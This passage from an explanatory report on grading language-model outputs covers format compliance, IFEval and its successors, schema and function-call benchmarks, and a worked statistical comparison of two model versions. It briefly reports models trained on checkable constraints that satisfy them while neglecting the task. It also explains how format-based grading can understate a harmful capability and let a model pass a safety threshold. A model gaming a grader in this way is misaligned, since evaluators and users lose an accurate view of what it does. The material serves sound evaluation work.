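Developers can game either kind of grading. A lenient grader may reward a model for listing every option, and a strict one may reward it for obeying the constraints while neglecting the task. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family with rewards for meeting checkable constraints. Its IFEval score rose from 81.1 to 92.2, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Their example is a request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. Models trained this way tend to meet the constraint at the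 expense of the recipe, whereas many other models do the reverse. A compliance score therefore needs a separate check that the response did what the user asked.

### When a low score is offered as reassurance

The purpose of a score determines which grading error is more dangerous. Suppose a developer considers a model safe to release if it solves fewer than 30% of the problems in a test of some harmful ability. The model solves 40%, but the grader can read only 60% of its correct answers, so it scores 24% and passes. Someone who wanted to misuse the model could still read the answers the grader missed.

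Failing to credit a correct answer here makes the model look safer than it is, so the evaluator should grade leniently and count unparsed outputs as possible successes. The upper bound is the score plus the unparsed share, 24% + 40% = 64%. Because this is far above the threshold, the test doesn't support the developer's claim until someone has examined the unparsed outputs. If the upper bound had been 28%, the test would have supported the claim even if every unparsed output were correct.

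Requiring a particular format can also lower a model's performance enough to hide an ability, as happened when Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to answer through a function call. A test of a harmful ability should therefore include the format in which the model performs best. When testing agents, evaluators should repair or retry malformed actions before concluding that the model can't do the task, since a determined user could do the same.

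False credit overstates a model's ability and can lead to unnecessary precautions, especially on hard tests. When a developer advertises a useful ability, false credit is instead the more serious error, because it makes the product look better than it is. In both cases, people can check the answers that decide the result.

### IFEval and its successors

IFEval, released in 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that short programs check. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) describes IFEval's 25 types of constraint, which cover formats such as JSON and lists, length, capitalization and content. *SEIF* (2026) gives the examples of writing more than 400 words and including a keyword exactly three times.

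Evaluators report four scores, and some average them, as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) does. The scores are strict and loose versions of two measures. The instruction-level score is the share of individual constraints that the model met, and the prompt-level score is the share of prompts for which it met every constraint. A response that meets two of three constraints adds two successes to the first measure and none to the second. Loose grading also checks the response without its first or last line and without some font markup, so an opening such as "Here is the JSON:" doesn't necessarily make the response fail.

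A good IFEval score doesn't guarantee readable answers on other benchmarks. The EuroLLM report contains both kinds of figure for three models:

| Model | IFEval | Share of correct GSM8K answers credited by regular expressions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.8 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 81.9 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 80.7 | 0.88 |

The models are almost equal on IFEval, but Gemma's answers were much easier to extract. Three models are too few to establish a general relationship, and the GSM8K shares come from 100 questions each. Still, the results show that measuring format compliance only with IFEval would lose information about how a model behaves under a particular prompt, so an evaluator still needs the parse rate for each benchmark.

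Models have also learned IFEval's constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues report that many leading models exceed 80%, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Their successor benchmark, IFBench, combines 58 new constraints with 300 prompts, and at its release in 2025 models such as Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%. Before the additional training, the Tülu model met 94.2% of IFEval's format constraints but only 35.2% of IFBench's. The training raised these figures to 99.2% and 64.3%. The new constraints may also be harder, so overfitting may not explain the whole gap, but a high IFEval score doesn't show that a model will reliably follow unfamiliar formats.

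Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, test a longer task. A model drafts a document on a given topic and has to follow constraints on particular sections, such as writing one section in German. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 examples with up to 80 constraints each. Programs check some constraints, and an LLM judge checks others, including what each section must cover. In a second version without an outline, every constraint applies to the whole response. These are selected scores from October 2026:

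| Model | Constraints by section | Constraints on whole response |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 nano is far behind the others in the first column but level with GPT-5.5 in the second, so instruction following doesn't seem to be a single skill that one score can measure. Models with similar averages also have different weaknesses. On constraints about code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98, while three other frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

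These scores measure content as well as format. Goldstein and colleagues chose this design so that a response with perfect formatting and no meaningful document would earn almost nothing. The design also makes grading less certain. Their judge reached an F1 of only 0.73 against human annotations, so small differences between models may come from the judge's errors.

Agents face longer instructions. *SEIF* describes AgentIF, a set of 707 instructions from 50 real agent applications. The instructions average 1,723 words and contain an average of 11.9 constraints, covering areas such as tools, formatting and safety.

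### Schemas and function calls

In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, Tan, D'Souza and Auer (2026) tested schema adherence directly by counting how many raw outputs had the required structure before any repair. Five models extracted information such as sample sizes, variables and effect sizes from 52 scientific papers and returned it as JSON. The team then repaired malformed outputs, first with fixed rules and then with a language model, before grading the content.

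The table covers the setup in which the models processed one paper at a time. The last column is the plain average of the four published extraction scores.

| Model | Format errors before repair | F1 after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 58.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 3.1% | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.4% | 57.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 41.5% | 58.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 65.4% | 52.2 |

The larger Qwen model had the highest average F1 although over 40% of its raw outputs were malformed. Its format errors were all wrong keys, such as "result" in place of "answers", which a program can usually repair. Strict grading would have given these outputs no credit. MiniMax had the lowest average F1 although it nearly always followed the format.

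Tan and colleagues call format compliance "orthogonal" to overall quality but don't report a correlation. The correlation in the figures above is −0.08, which fits their description. But with only five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.90 to 0.86, so the relationship could still be strong in either direction.

The same calculation gives −0.53 for the setup in which the models received all of a field's papers at once. Most errors in that setup were empty lists, which the study counts as format errors even when the key is correct. An empty list usually means the model found nothing to report, and repairing the format cannot supply the missing content. A compliance score should count empty lists separately from malformed outputs.

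In function calling, a model must choose a function and its arguments as well as follow the required syntax. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a standard benchmark for this ability. According to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, the fourth version tests format sensitivity, web search and memory as building blocks for agents. The leaderboard reports format sensitivity separately and gives it no weight in the total score, but syntax still affects the other parts because a call must be parseable to count as correct.

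### A reporting procedure for two model versions

In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator gives 1,000 questions to an old and a new version of a model, with the same prompt and token limit, and saves every output. The prompt requires the last line to be "Answer:" followed by the answer. The strict rule accepts only outputs that end this way, so its parse rate also measures format compliance. An LLM judge then grades the same outputs leniently.

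| Measure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Strict score | 72.0% | 64.0% |
| Parse rate | 97.0% | 84.0% |
| Lenient score | 74.0% | 78.0% |
| Score after hand-checking | 73.8% | 76.6% |

The strict scores show that a program relying on the "Answer:" line would receive a correct answer eight percentage points less often after the update, but the model may not have become worse at the problems. If the strict rule makes no errors on the outputs it reads, the old version's true accuracy on these questions is between 72% and 75% and the new version's is between 64% and 80%, so either could be better.

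The new version has the higher lenient score, but the judge may have given it more false credit. In this example, the judge credits every answer that the strict rule credits, plus 20 more for the old version and 140 more for the new one. People read these 160 answers without knowing which version wrote them, and confirm 18 from the old version and 126 from the new one. Removing the unconfirmed credits reduces the gain from 4.0 points to 2.8.

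Both graders could still make the same error, so the evaluator also samples 300 outputs per version on which the graders agree. If people find no mistakes in these samples, the error rate among outputs where the graders agree is probably below 1% for each version. Even if the remaining errors all favored the new version, it would still lead by about one point on these questions.

The last step compares the corrected marks question by question:

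| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 690 | 48 |
| Old version wrong | 76 | 186 |

If neither version were better, a paired test would produce a split at least as uneven as 76 to 48 about 1.5% of the time. The gain of 2.8 points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 5.0. Treating the results as two independent samples would nearly double the standard error and make the gain no longer significant. The evaluator can report that the new version solves somewhat more problems and follows the requested format less often. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions but not for the remaining grading errors, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

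Human review would take most of the time. The small classifier in *BERT-as-a-Judge* takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, so it could grade all 2,000 outputs in under seven minutes. MedVision's much larger judge takes about 13 hours on two H100 GPUs to grade nearly half a million responses, or roughly a tenth of a second each. At one minute per answer, people would need less than three hours to review the 160 disagreements and another ten hours to review the 600 agreements.

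An evaluator can often stop earlier. If the new version had scored 80% under the strict rule, its lowest possible accuracy would have exceeded the old version's highest, 75%. The evaluator could then skip the judge and most of the hand-checking, but should still check a small sample to confirm that the strict rule reads answers correctly. This comparison takes the size of the gap into account, unlike a fixed cutoff such as the 0.95 parse rate that Adeyemi and colleagues require.
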